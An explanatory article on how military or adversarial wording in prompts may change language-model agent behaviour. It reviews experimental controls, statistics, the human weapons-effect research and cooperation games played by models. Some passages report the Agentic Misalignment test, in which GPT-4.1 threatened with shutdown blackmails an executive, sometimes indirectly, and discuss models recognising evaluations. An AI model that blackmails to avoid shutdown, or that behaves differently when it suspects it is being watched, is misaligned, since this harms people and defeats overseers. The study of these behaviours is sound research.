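# Effects of military or adversarial framing in prompts on language model agent behaviour

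## What counts as a framing effect and how it is measured

A language model is a computer program that continues text. An agent is a language model connected to software tools so that it can choose and carry out actions over several steps. Developers instruct agents in ordinary language, and sometimes use words from war or rivalry. They might call the agent a "commander", its task a "mission" and a competing firm "the enemy". Military framing is wording drawn from war or the armed forces. Adversarial framing is broader and covers any wording that presents others as opponents, rivals, targets or threats.

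Interest in whether military or adversarial wording changes what agents do has two sources. Psychologists have long argued over the weapons effect, the claim that seeing a weapon, or a word for one, makes people more aggressive, and a system that learned from human writing might show something similar. Armed forces have also begun to test language models as advisers, and researchers have had them play simulated wars. Any answer depends first on what counts as a framing effect, because a prompt with military wording usually differs from a peaceful one in more than its wording.

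### What an agent reads

Before any task or user message, the model receives a system prompt containing the developer's standing instructions. This prompt usually describes the agent's role, its objective and the tools it can use. At every step of the task, the model reads the whole prompt again, including the role and tool names, along with what has happened so far. It then writes either text or a request to use a tool. Software carries out any request and adds the result to what the model reads at the next step.

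Louis Thomson broke one such prompt into parts in a post about Prism, a tool that automates experiments on AI evaluations. The prompt belongs to a test called Agentic Misalignment, in which a model with access to a company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The system prompt gives the model a name, a goal, an email tool and a private scratchpad for reasoning, and adds that "working independently from your user is a strength". The prompt contains no military language, but such language could be added to any of those parts.

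A short invented prompt can be given a neutral or a martial framing. The neutral version reads: "You are the coordinator of a delivery team. Your task is to get six trucks to the northern depot by Friday. A second team uses the same road. You can send a message, change your route or close the road." The martial version reads: "You are the commander of a delivery unit. Your mission is to get six trucks to the northern depot by Friday. A second unit uses the same road. You can send a message, change your route or close the road." The versions differ only in four nouns, so the situation and the available actions are the same. In both, closing the road is the aggressive choice because it cuts off the other group.

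### Wording, facts, permission and actions

Martial prompts are rarely so well behaved. A developer who reaches for the language of war tends to change several things together.

| What changes | Example, starting from the delivery prompt | Framing effect in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Wording alone | "Task" becomes "mission" | Yes |
| Facts | "The second unit has fired on your trucks" | No |
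| Objective or permission | "You may close the road without asking anyone" | No |
| Available actions | A new tool that disables other people's trucks | No |

In the strict sense, a framing effect is a change in behaviour that wording causes while the facts, rules, objectives and available actions stay the same. An agent that closes a road after reading that the neighbours shot at its trucks does not show a framing effect, because it is responding to new information, perhaps sensibly. Closing the road because the prompt gave permission does not count either, since the agent is then following an instruction.

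The phrase "win at any cost" changes several things at once. "Win" replaces the objective of arriving with that of beating somebody, and it implies that an opponent exists. "At any cost" permits the agent to ignore harm and expense. The phrase also sounds warlike. The agent has the same tools as before, but it may now consider options that had seemed off limits, such as blocking the road. If road closures rise after a developer adds the phrase, that comparison can't show which of these changes caused the rise. An experimenter could separate the effects of vocabulary and permission by testing four prompts, a civilian and a martial version with a plain sentence telling the agent to disregard harm or expense to others, and the same two versions without it. The effect of vocabulary is the difference between civilian and martial versions that give the same permission.

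Even then, words carry information. "Commander" suggests armed force, authority and perhaps a war in progress, and a model that infers these things has not obviously made a mistake. The best remedy is to state the doubtful facts in both versions (the second team is friendly, there is no conflict, the agent has the same authority), although this weakens the frame. Developers who want to know whether their existing military prompt is risky may reasonably prefer to test the whole prompt as it stands. This would show what the prompt does, but not whether its vocabulary is the cause.

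Researchers use "framing" in both senses. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six models in 13,590 scenarios and varied the "framing" from an explicit ban on manipulation to explicit authorisation of it. The strict definition would count that as a change in permission, not framing. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used the strict sense. It gave seven models the same medical, financial, educational and legal decisions and described the same odds in two ways, for example as an 80% chance of success or a 20% chance of not succeeding. The recommendation (yes, no or uncertain) changed in 32.4% of cases. Direct flips between yes and no made up only 0.63%, and nearly all the changes were to or from "uncertain". The study tested single answers to requests for advice, with no military content, so it shows that wording can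 matter under tight control but not whether military wording does.

### Building the comparison

A sound test needs matched prompts like the delivery pair, and several paraphrases of each. With only one pair, an effect of the framing can't be separated from an effect of the particular wording. *Read and Ignore (2026)*, a study of self-directed agents, includes a pilot of 80 runs in which wording mattered a great deal. One model probed the boundaries of its environment in 2.7 to 3.7 turns per run under the original prompt, and in 0.0 to 0.1 turns under rewordings with the same meaning. In another scenario, a model said it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original wording, 0% with one paraphrase and 100% with another. With differences this large, an experiment that compared one martial sentence with one neutral sentence could have appeared to show a large framing effect in either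 direction. However, the broad type of outcome for each model stayed the same under every rewording.

Paraphrases also provide a baseline for judging the size of a framing effect. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models two conflicting roles at once and recorded how the answers handled the conflict. They compared the distributions of answers using total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The average distance was 0.283 between three ways of framing the double role and 0.032 between rewordings of one framing. A military framing deserves attention when its effect is larger than that of such rewordings. The paraphrases must measure the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) lists what has to stay constant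 across them: the task or rubric, any inserted content, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring mode.

The neutral version serves as the baseline, but a military version might differ from it only because a prompt about commanders is more dramatic than one about coordinators. A third version should therefore use a vivid frame without enemies or weapons, such as an expedition leader whose party crosses the mountains with the same six trucks and three tools. Prompt length also needs a control. Thomson's tool tested whether the sentences about working independently encouraged blackmail by running GPT-4.1 with the original prompt, with those sentences deleted, and with dull sentences of similar length in their place, forty times each. The model used the affair as leverage in 85%, 88% and 90% of runs respectively, so neither the content nor the length of the sentences seems to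 have affected whether it did so. *Preference Is Not Permission (2026)*, on agents that shop for a user, uses more controls, with 24 paraphrases and 8 placebo edits that change only irrelevant details such as clause order.

Each prompt also needs many runs, because a model's output is partly random and the same prompt can lead to different actions. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks (2026)* points out that with one sample per prompt, chance variation can be mistaken for an effect of wording. Zhang and colleagues checked for this in a smaller set with conversational prompts: answers disagreed in 7.1% of comparisons when the frame was the same and in 34.3% when it differed. Every run should start with no memory of earlier ones.

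Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against removing the randomness by setting the model's temperature, the control that governs it, to zero, because this changes the behaviour under study. In the simplest case, where one word decides the action, a model that closes the road 45% of the time under neutral wording and 55% under martial wording would show rates of 0% and 100% at temperature zero. Rates of 12% and 21% would both become 0%. Changes in wording can also still affect the results at temperature zero, even when the meaning stays the same. In an early military example, *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) gave models at temperature zero twenty versions of one crisis briefing, all with the same meaning. The advice still varied, for most models about as much as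 it did with identical prompts at a temperature of 0.2.

Finally, the outcome should be an action the experimenter defined in advance, such as closing the road. Stated intentions are a poor substitute. In Thomson's blackmail runs, the affair appeared in the private scratchpad as possible leverage almost every time, including in runs where no email used it.

### An invented example with numbers

In an invented example, an experimenter runs the delivery agent 400 times with neutral wording and 400 times with military wording. The agent closes the road in 48 neutral runs (12%) and 84 military runs (21%), a difference of 9 percentage points.

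The standard error estimates how far such a difference would typically stray by chance if the experimenter repeated everything. For two proportions from independent runs it is

SE = √(0.12 × 0.88 / 400 + 0.21 × 0.79 / 400) ≈ 0.026,

or 2.6 points. The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here 9 ± 5.1, which gives about 3.9 to 14.1 points. Zero lies well outside, and the martial wording appears to have an effect.

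That calculation treats all 800 runs as independent. Suppose instead that each arm used 10 wordings with 40 runs apiece. Runs that share a wording tend to resemble one another, and the intra-wording correlation, written ρ, expresses how much: at 0 they are no more alike than any other runs, and at 1 every run of a wording ends the same way. The variance then grows by a factor that statisticians call the design effect,

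1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of runs per wording. With m = 40 and ρ = 0.05 this is 1 + 39 × 0.05 = 2.95. The standard error grows by the square root of that, about 1.72, and the interval widens to about 0.2 to 17.8 points. In effect the 400 runs in each arm are worth about 136 independent ones. Even this is a little generous. With only ten wordings in each arm, a careful analyst would replace 1.96 by about 2.10, and the interval would then run from about −0.4 to 18.4 and include zero.

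A correlation of 0.05 is low compared with what real data often show. *Who Gets Named (2026)*, a study of which individuals models mention in their answers, reports a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. With 20 answers per prompt, the design effect was 5.90, so 2,400 answers carried as much information as about 407 independent ones. Miller found that accounting for related questions roughly tripled the standard error on one reading test.

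Adding more runs of the same wordings does little to narrow the interval. At ρ = 0.05, ten wordings are equivalent to at most 10 / 0.05 = 200 independent runs per arm, however many times each wording is run. Spreading the same 400 runs over 40 wordings of 10 runs each lowers the design effect to 1.45 and narrows the interval to about 2.9 to 15.1. Matching each martial wording with a neutral one also helps, because taking the difference within each pair removes the effects of quirks that both wordings share. Miller recommends the same procedure for comparing two models on one set of questions.

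### Floors, ceilings and judges

A frame cannot raise a rate that is already near 100% (a ceiling effect) or lower one that is at zero (a floor effect). In Thomson's investigation, Claude Opus 4.6 never used the affair as leverage, with or without the sentences about independence, while GPT-4.1 nearly always did. Neither result is much of a guide to how the models would respond in a milder scenario. In Zaman and colleagues' email-sorting task, the Claude model also stayed at zero almost throughout, even with explicit permission to manipulate. Given the same permission, four of the other five models exceeded 0.25 on the scale of suppressed messages. Flat results may reflect a firm refusal or a test that never reached the point where wording matters. Small samples add to the doubt, because a model whose true rate is 7% will still show no instances of the behaviour in forty runs about one time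 in eighteen. A pilot to find scenarios with moderate baseline rates is usually worth running.

Counting the actions can also introduce errors. A fixed rule can score actions recorded in a log, such as the agent closing the road, and Zaman and colleagues scored their main outcomes this way. Free text is harder to score, and many experimenters use a model judge, a second language model that reads each transcript and assigns a label. The judge that came with the blackmail test caught all 72 transcripts in which GPT-4.1 pressed the executive directly, but none of the 39 in which the model worked only through a third party, for example by asking a colleague to apply the pressure. If a change of wording had moved the model from direct to indirect blackmail, the judge would have wrongly recorded a drop in blackmail.

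Military wording is a particular risk here because it tends to appear in the transcript that the judge reads. In another invented case, the agent closes the road in 12% of runs under both frames, and the judge catches every closure. The judge also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless neutral runs and, only because their transcripts mention missions and units, 15% of the harmless military ones. The measured rates are then 16.4% and 25.2%, a difference of almost 9 points even though the agent's behaviour is the same under both frames.

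Repeating the judgement does little to fix this, because a judge tends to repeat its mistakes. On one benchmark, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications (2025)* found that ten ratings of an item by the same model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. Researchers can better protect against the problem by hiding the experimental condition from the judge, removing frame words from the transcript where possible, and checking a sample from each arm against human labels.

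### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that somebody is probably testing it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a project that included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, asked 12 models to judge whether each of 746 transcripts came from an evaluation (413 did) or from real use (333 did). The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Within each company's family, the newest model did best. These scores measure how well models recognise tests when asked, and do not show that models raise the question unprompted or act on the answer.

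The evidence is mixed on whether models act differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models (2026)* cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks that they were under test had little effect on their behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention (2026)* cites experiments by Abdelnabi and Salem that used steering, which changes a model's internal activity directly. Altering the activity linked to test recognition changed how readily models complied with harmful requests. The two findings can both be right, because recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it are separate, and a model may do the first without the second.

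A prompt with commanders and enemies may look more like a game or a test than a prompt about a delivery team does. Li and colleagues note that a model that recognises a test may behave well because it expects scrutiny, or badly because it concludes that nothing real is at stake. The 9-point difference in the delivery example could therefore come from suspicion rather than directly from the martial meaning of the words, and a result of zero could mean that two effects cancelled out. Experimenters can check by showing the finished transcripts from each arm to a fresh copy of the model and asking whether they come from a test. They have to keep this question out of the original runs because it would itself raise suspicion. If the martial transcripts look more like tests than the neutral ones, the vivid control frame becomes the more informative comparison, provided that it looks as artificial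 as the martial frame.

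## The weapons effect and other situational cues in people

Psychologists have argued about the weapons effect since 1967. Most of their experiments used real guns or pictures of guns, but a few used only words, and these are more relevant to how a prompt's vocabulary might affect an agent. There is fair evidence that weapons bring aggressive thoughts to mind, but much weaker evidence that they make people act more aggressively. The clearest human case of a label changing behaviour comes from an experiment that did not involve weapons.

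### Guns beside the shock key

In *Weapons as Aggression-Eliciting Stimuli*, Berkowitz and LePage (1967) set out to show that the sight of a gun could elicit aggression from someone who was already angry. They told each of 100 male students at the University of Wisconsin that he and a partner were in a study of reactions to stress. The partner was working for the experimenters. Each man wrote down ideas for solving a business problem, and the other would then grade them by giving him electric shocks, from one for very good work to ten for very bad.

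The student was graded first, receiving either one shock or seven regardless of what he had written. The men who got seven rated themselves as significantly angrier. He then moved to the room with the shock key to grade his partner. Some students found only the key on the table. Others found a shotgun and a revolver beside it, which the experimenter told them to disregard. He said either that the guns belonged to the partner, who was using them in his own research, or that somebody else had left them there. Another group, who had all received seven shocks, found badminton racquets and shuttlecocks near the key, to test whether any object there would make people less restrained.

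The table gives the average number of shocks the students then delivered. Each group had 15 men, except the racquet group, which had 10.

| On the table | Shocks given by men who had received one | Shocks given by men who had received seven |
|---|---|---|
| Guns, said to be the partner's | 2.60 | 6.07 |
| Guns, said to be somebody else's | 2.20 | 5.67 |
| Only the shock key | 3.07 | 4.67 |
| Badminton racquets | no such group | 4.60 |

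Provoked men gave an average of one to one and a half more shocks when guns were present. Psychologists often express such a difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. The spread within these groups implies a d of roughly 0.8 to 1.1, which is surprisingly large for objects that the experimenter had told people to ignore.

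Both gun groups gave significantly more shocks than the racquet group, but only the men who thought the guns were their partner's gave significantly more than those who saw the key alone. The total duration of the shocks did not differ reliably among the provoked groups. The main statistical result was an interaction, meaning that the effect of the guns depended on provocation. On average, men gave 1.2 more shocks with guns present if they had been provoked, and about 0.7 fewer if they had received only a single shock. That decrease was not significant in itself, but it accounted for more than a third of the interaction. Berkowitz and LePage had expected weapons to make attacks more intense in general.

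The students may also have guessed what the experimenters wanted, since guns are unusual in a psychology laboratory and an obliging student could have taken them as a hint. Berkowitz and LePage replied that nobody voiced suspicions about the guns, that the men who had received one shock did not act on the hint, and that people who know what a study is about often avoid behaviour that others disapprove of. They also looked at the 39 men whose data they had discarded, 21 of them for suspecting the partner. In this group, provoked men gave an average of 5.83 shocks with guns present and 4.50 without, much as in the main sample. These replies weaken the objection, but an obliging student might still have retaliated only when provoked, and Berkowitz and LePage conceded that one experiment can't exclude every alternative.

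An earlier experiment by Loew, reported in an unpublished dissertation that Berkowitz and LePage cite, is closer to prompting a model. Students spoke either 20 aggressive words or 20 neutral ones aloud as part of a learning task. They then chose the strength of the electric shocks they gave a peer for his mistakes. Those who had spoken the aggressive words chose significantly stronger shocks, although nobody had provoked them.

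### From weapons to aggressive thoughts

*Effects of Situational Cues on Aggressive Behavior* (Engelhardt and Bartholow, 2013) cites both successful and failed attempts by other researchers in the 1970s to repeat the 1967 result. Researchers later turned to priming, in which a cue influences a later response that does not logically depend on it. The usual explanation is that memory links related concepts, so seeing a gun partly activates ideas such as hurting and attacking.

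Anderson, Benjamin and Bartholow tested that link in 1998, in two experiments that Engelhardt and Bartholow review. In one, 32 participants saw the name of a weapon or an animal on a screen for just over a second. After a short pause, they read aloud, as fast as they could, a second word that was either aggressive, such as "assault", or not. They read aggressive words 5 milliseconds more slowly than other words after animal names, but 9 milliseconds faster after weapon names. This shift of 14 milliseconds, on reading times of nearly 700, corresponds to a d of 0.38. In the other experiment, 92 students saw drawings of weapons and plants, and the shift was 6 milliseconds (d = 0.29).

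Engelhardt and Bartholow define aggression as an action intended to harm somebody who wants to avoid the harm, so reading "assault" slightly faster after seeing a weapon is not itself aggression. In the General Aggression Model, the most influential theory in the field, a cue may activate aggressive thoughts, but the person then appraises the situation and can decide not to act on them. Loersch and Payne's Situated Inference Model adds that a cue should affect behaviour only if people mistake the thoughts it produces for their own reaction to the situation. Somebody who realises that the gun on the table prompted an aggressive thought should discount it. Both theories therefore allow a cue to have a clear effect on reading times and none on behaviour.

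The thoughts that a weapon activates also depend on what it means to the person who sees it, a point Bartholow and Anderson (2004) take from Berkowitz. Their group compared people who hunted or shot for sport with people who did not. Engelhardt and Bartholow report that hunters had fewer aggressive thoughts and behaved less aggressively after seeing hunting guns than after seeing assault guns, while non-hunters responded to both kinds in largely the same way. Brad Bushman, a psychologist who has long defended the weapons effect, later found that a gun's use also matters. According to Science Trends' *The “Weapons Effect”*, guns for shooting people primed aggressive thoughts whether a "good guy" or a "bad guy" held them, but the guns of Olympic target shooters did not. Bushman measured only thoughts, as PsyPost's *Study finds guns automatically prime aggressive thoughts* (2019) notes.

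### What the pooled studies show

Benjamin recalls that by the early 1990s the literature was so confusing that two chapters in the same book examined mostly the same studies and reached opposite conclusions. A meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies, was supposed to settle such disputes.

Carlson, Marcus-Newhall and Miller published a meta-analysis in 1990. According to Engelhardt and Bartholow, it found that weapons had basically zero effect on aggression on average, but a strong effect among participants who were not suspicious or apprehensive about the procedure. Joseph Hilgard tried to reproduce the analysis in *The weapons priming effect, pt 2* (2016), a post on his blog Crystal Prison Zone, and found this difficult even with much of the data. He warned that if Carlson and colleagues had entered several effects from one study, they would have counted some control groups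 two or three times and made the average look more precise than it was.

Defenders of the weapons effect regard unsuspicious participants as the fair test, since people who sense that a researcher is watching for aggression will restrain themselves. This is reasonable and fits the Situated Inference Model, but it fits poorly with the 1967 experiment. The men whose data the experimenters discarded, many of them for suspicion, also gave more shocks when guns were present, and defenders at the time cited this as evidence that suspicion made no difference.

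Benjamin, Kepes and Bushman published a much larger meta-analysis in 2018, covering 78 independent studies from 1967 to 2017, with 7,668 participants and 151 effect sizes. Before any correction for missing studies, weapons increased aggressive thoughts, hostile appraisals (judgements that other people are hostile or mean harm) and aggressive behaviour, but did not significantly increase angry feelings.

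After an early version of the review appeared online in 2017, Hilgard noticed an error in how the three reviewers had combined outcomes within studies, and the reviewers found a separate coding error while checking. Retraction Watch's *After losing two video game-violence papers, co-author’s weapons paper is flagged* (2017) reproduces the journal's notice, in which the reviewers urged more caution about the size of the effect on behaviour. Even after the reanalysis, some of the averages were not robust to publication bias, and the reviewers concluded that the published literature tends to overestimate the weapons effect for some outcomes.

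Publication bias arises because researchers and journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. If ten laboratories test an effect that doesn't exist and only the one with the largest chance result publishes, the published estimate will be well above zero. Reviewers try to correct for this by estimating the unpublished results, but their methods can disagree widely. Hilgard gave an example from the neighbouring research on violent video games in Crystal Prison Zone (2017). The uncorrected correlation between playing such a game in an experiment and behaving aggressively afterwards was 0.21. One correction lowered it to 0.18 and another to 0.08. An experiment would need 140 participants for a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.21, but 960 for a correlation of 0.08.

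Benjamin has since come to doubt the original claim that guns affect provoked people in particular. In *The interaction of mere exposure to weapons and provocation*, Benjamin (2021) tested this claim with p-curve analysis, which checks whether significant p-values cluster near zero. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if no effect exists. Such a cluster is expected when an effect is real, but not when the significant results are due to luck. Benjamin found eleven studies that had varied both weapons and provocation and measured aggressive behaviour. Five did not report the necessary statistic and three found no significant interaction, which left three for the analysis. The result was inconclusive about whether the studies contained real evidence, but Benjamin saw little to suggest that the effect as first proposed was replicable.

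The weapons effect still has defenders. *The Weapons Effect*, a more recent review chapter, concludes that merely seeing a weapon, even a toy one, can increase aggression in both sexes and at all ages, whether or not people have been provoked. The breadth of this claim is impressive only if each result is secure. The unprovoked men in the 1967 study showed no increase in aggression, so a claim that includes them differs somewhat from the one Berkowitz and LePage tested.

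### The wider dispute over priming

The weapons effect is part of a larger debate about whether incidental cues can change behaviour. In 1996, Bargh, Chen and Burrows had students unscramble sentences containing words associated with old age, and reported that the students then walked more slowly down a corridor. Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012 with more participants, timed the walk with infrared sensors, and found no slowing. In a further experiment, they told some experimenters to expect slow walking, and participants slowed only in those experimenters' sessions.

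Another replication bears more directly on aggressive wording. In 1979 Srull and Wyer had people unscramble sentences that were mostly hostile or mostly neutral, and then judge a character whose behaviour was ambiguous. Those given mostly hostile sentences rated him about 3 points more hostile on a scale from 0 to 10. In 2018 McCarthy and colleagues organised a replication in which 22 laboratories tested more than 5,000 people, following a plan fixed in advance. The difference was 0.08 points. Hostile wording had almost no effect on how people judged the character, even though judgements are easier to shift than actions.

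The best recent evidence that primes do affect behaviour is a 2023 meta-analysis by Dai and colleagues. They combined roughly 350 experiments that measured what people did after a prime, and found a moderate average effect (d a little over a third). They reported that the effect remained after their checks for bias.

Critics answer that an average of selectively published studies is still biased, whatever correction the reviewers apply, and that replications with fixed plans found effects near zero. Defenders reply that a prime works through people's associations with it, so materials from 1979 may have lost their meaning by 2018. The comparison of hunters with non-hunters gives this defence some support. But it is less persuasive if every failed replication can be explained as a change of meaning, because then no result could show that the theory is wrong. Engelhardt and Bartholow accept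 that cues affect aggression, but they similarly complain that it is difficult to derive falsifiable predictions from the General Aggression Model.

The planned replications deserve more weight for the particular effects they tested, because nobody could leave out an unwelcome result. Dai and colleagues' average covers many kinds of prime and behaviour. Some of those primes could work well while others do nothing, so the average provides little evidence about weapons or hostile words specifically.

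### The Wall Street Game

A prime in these experiments is meant to be unrelated to the later task, but people can reasonably take a task's name as a clue to what the task is about. The best-known experiment on task names (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004) is the closest human counterpart to changing the labels in an agent's prompt.

The participants played a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The experimenters told some pairs that the game was called the "Community Game" and others that it was called the "Wall Street Game". The rules and payoffs were identical. About two thirds of players cooperated in the first round of the Community Game, compared with about one third in the Wall Street Game,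 and the gap remained large in later rounds.

For players, the experimenters chose Stanford students whose dormitory advisers expected them to be especially cooperative or especially likely to defect. The game's label affected the students' choices much more than the advisers had expected, while their reputations did not predict what they did. A second experiment, with trainee pilots in the Israeli air force and Hebrew versions of the names, produced a similar pattern.

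This meets the strict definition of a framing effect, and the gap of over 30 percentage points is far larger than one would expect from the priming literature. However, the samples were small, and the experiment used only one pair of names. It had no neutral name for comparison, so it is unclear whether "Wall Street" discouraged cooperation, "Community" encouraged it, or both. Neither name is military, although "Wall Street" suggests rivalry. Researchers have since used the design for games between language models.

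The label could also have worked by changing what players expected of each other, without making anybody more selfish. Both players heard the same name, so a student who was willing to cooperate might have defected in the Wall Street Game because he expected the other player to defect.

### How a cue might act on a person

Psychologists have proposed several ways a cue could lead to an aggressive act. The evidence for them is uneven, and whether language models have anything comparable is a separate question.

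The explanation based on accessible thoughts has the most direct support. In the reading-time experiments, weapon names and pictures made aggressive words come to mind more easily, although the effects were small. There is less evidence that these thoughts affect behaviour. Researchers who compared hunters with non-hunters measured both thoughts and behaviour and found that they varied together, but this does not show that the thoughts caused the behaviour.

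The weapons effect seems to depend more on people already being angry than on weapons making them angrier. In the 1967 experiment, the seven shocks made the men angry before they saw any guns, and their mood ratings after retaliating did not vary systematically with the objects on the table. This is a weak test, because Berkowitz and LePage suspected that many men had repeated their earlier ratings. But in the 2018 meta-analysis, weapons also did not significantly increase angry feelings, even before correction.

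Bodily arousal, such as a faster heartbeat or sweating, is the third internal state in the General Aggression Model, alongside thoughts and feelings. The weapons experiments described here do not directly support its role in the model. The men in the 1967 study wore electrodes on their fingers, supposedly to record skin responses to stress, but the published results include no such recordings.

A cue could also change how a person appraises the situation. Engelhardt and Bartholow describe a supporting experiment by Pedersen and colleagues that used alcohol cues instead of weapons. Participants saw words for alcoholic or other drinks during a word-recognition task, then received criticism of an essay they had written and chose how long the critic should hold a hand in painfully cold water. The alcohol words led them to choose longer times only when the criticism was ambiguous. When it was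 plainly insulting, everybody chose a fairly harsh response. Pedersen and colleagues repeated the finding in a second experiment, where the effect faded quickly over 15 minutes. The pattern makes sense if the words affected how people interpreted an unclear remark. The hostile-sentence replication is a reason for caution, because the character's behaviour was also ambiguous there, yet the sentences hardly changed how people saw him.

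Identity or role is the least tested route in this literature. A person who sees himself as a soldier or a trader may do what he thinks soldiers or traders do, without feeling angry or having violent thoughts. The hunters' responses show that a person's history with guns matters, but Engelhardt and Bartholow attribute those responses to experience with guns, and nobody assigned the participants to be hunters. The name "Wall Street Game" might have led students to think of themselves as traders, but it could equally have changed what they expected of the other player, and the experiment had no condition that would separate the two explanations.

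## Cooperation games described as alliances or contests

In the Wall Street Game experiment, changing the game's name could halve cooperation among students, even though the payoffs stayed the same. Researchers have since had language models play similar games, describing the other player as an ally or an enemy, or the group as a team or as rivals. Models generally cooperate less with players described as enemies, but most of these experiments changed more than the label. In comparisons that came closer to changing only the label, the effects were small or not clearly related to how hostile the words were.

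### What the payoffs imply

The table shows the usual payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma, with the player's own points first.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If a player believes the other will cooperate with probability p, cooperating earns 3p points on average and defecting earns 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p. Defecting earns 1 + p more, which is positive for any p. The word "enemy" may lower p, but in a single round a player who cares only about its own points should defect whether the other is called an ally or an enemy.

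A label can matter in a single round if the player also values the other player's points. With these payoffs, a player who values each of the other's points at more than two thirds of one of its own should always cooperate. A model could reasonably interpret "ally" as a hint that its developer wants it to value the other side's points, but then the label has changed the model's objective.

In repeated play, even a selfish player can have good reason to respond to the label "ally" or "enemy". Suppose each round has an 80% chance of leading to another, so a game lasts five rounds on average. The other player might always defect, or might be a reciprocator, who cooperates until somebody defects and then defects for good. Against a reciprocator, reciprocating earns an average of 15 points and always defecting earns 9. Against a constant defector, reciprocating earns 4 and always defecting earns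 5. Reciprocating is therefore the better of the two if the chance of meeting a reciprocator is above one in seven. A selfish player who puts that chance at 50% for an ally and 10% for an enemy should reciprocate with the ally and always defect against the enemy.

This reasoning is weaker when both players know which round is the last. Neither has a selfish reason to cooperate in that round, so neither has one in the round before, and so on back to the start. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports part of this pattern in agents running on Google's Gemini Pro. In a market game, two agents cut their output from 5 units each, the selfish equilibrium, to 3.75, which was best for the pair. One of them raised its output again in the last two rounds, although what the agents called each other had not changed. In a second game, the prompt for cooperative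 play also advised agents to make low bids and punish opponents who exploited them, so the cooperation that followed is weak evidence of an effect of wording.

### Allies and enemies

*Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023) was an early comparison of how payoffs and setting affect models' choices. It tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 on four two-player games, including the prisoner's dilemma, in five settings that ranged from diplomacy and business to a conversation between friends. GPT-3.5 responded strongly to the setting and reasoned poorly about payoffs. GPT-4 relied mainly on the payoffs, although it tended to sort games into two crude categories. LLaMA-2 distinguished better between the games but still responded to the setting. Lorè and Heydari warned that an opponent who describes the game could exploit this sensitivity. All three models are now several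 generations old.

Engel, Grossmann and Ockenfels (2024), in *Integrating Machine Behavior into Human Subject Experiments*, argue that labels work by changing what players expect of each other and what they consider appropriate. They cite an earlier experiment with people in which calling the game a "competition" sharply reduced cooperation, while an "enemy" frame had no significant effect. In their own preregistered prisoner's dilemma experiments, wording strongly affected GPT models that played each other. The effects were weaker and followed a different pattern when the models played people. This difference is consistent with labels changing expectations about a particular partner, but does not prove it.

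*Framing the Game* (Robinson and Burden, 2025) is the largest test of ally and enemy framing. Robinson and Burden wanted models to respond to a situation instead of recognising a payoff table, so they had Llama 3.3 70B turn the standard payoffs into short stories and told it to leave out the numbers. The stories covered ten topics, including sport, business and world politics in three different centuries. Each was set in the real world or an imaginary one, and the two parties were allies, neutral acquaintances or enemies. There were 100 stories for every combination, or about 6,000 in total. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the same Llama model then chose an action for one party, after being told to ignore any future dealings.

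| Model | Cooperation with allies | With neutral parties | With enemies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% | 61% | 44% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% | 53% | about 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54% | 49% | 40% |

Claude's figure for enemies is calculated from its averages in the other conditions. Cooperation rates differed by 14 to 28 percentage points between allies and enemies, far more than the sampling error of about 2 points on each rate. Whether the story was set in a real or imaginary world made little difference on average. GPT-4o cooperated in 59% of both kinds of story, and Claude, the most affected model, cooperated in 53% of real and 57% of imaginary ones. But the difference was large for some combinations of topic and relationship. In stories about allies in fifth-century politics, GPT-4o cooperated 98% of the time in the real world and 37% in an imaginary one. For most models, the topic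 mattered more than the relationship. Llama cooperated in 75% of stories about twenty-first-century world politics and 26% of those about sport.

The stories about allies and enemies differ in much more than what they call the players. In one published example, two imaginary enemies can form a temporary alliance to explore crystal caves or fight a battle for them. In another, two imaginary allies choose between developing new magic and studying ancient artifacts. Defecting means starting a battle in the first story and doing a different kind of research in the second, so a model might avoid or prefer either option for reasons unrelated to the players' relationship. In a Cold War story, a military build-up is the cooperative choice, because Britain and the United States do best together if both send more forces to Europe.

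Llama also got some of the payoffs wrong. In one story, a Roman and a Persian ruler can each build an army or invest in the economy. A ruler who arms alone does best and one who invests alone does worst, which makes arming the selfish choice. But arming is Decision A, the cooperative option in the other published examples. If Robinson and Burden scored this story the same way, they counted a model that armed as cooperating.

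The experiment presented every story with the options in both orders. Swapping the order changed 15% of the choices by Claude and Llama and 21% of those by GPT-4o. Order cannot explain the gap between allies and enemies, because both kinds of story appeared in both orders, but its effect shows how easily an irrelevant detail can change a single decision. The experiment provides good evidence that models cooperate less in stories about enemies, but it cannot separate the effect of the word "enemy" from that of the plots Llama wrote around it.

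### Teammates and rivals

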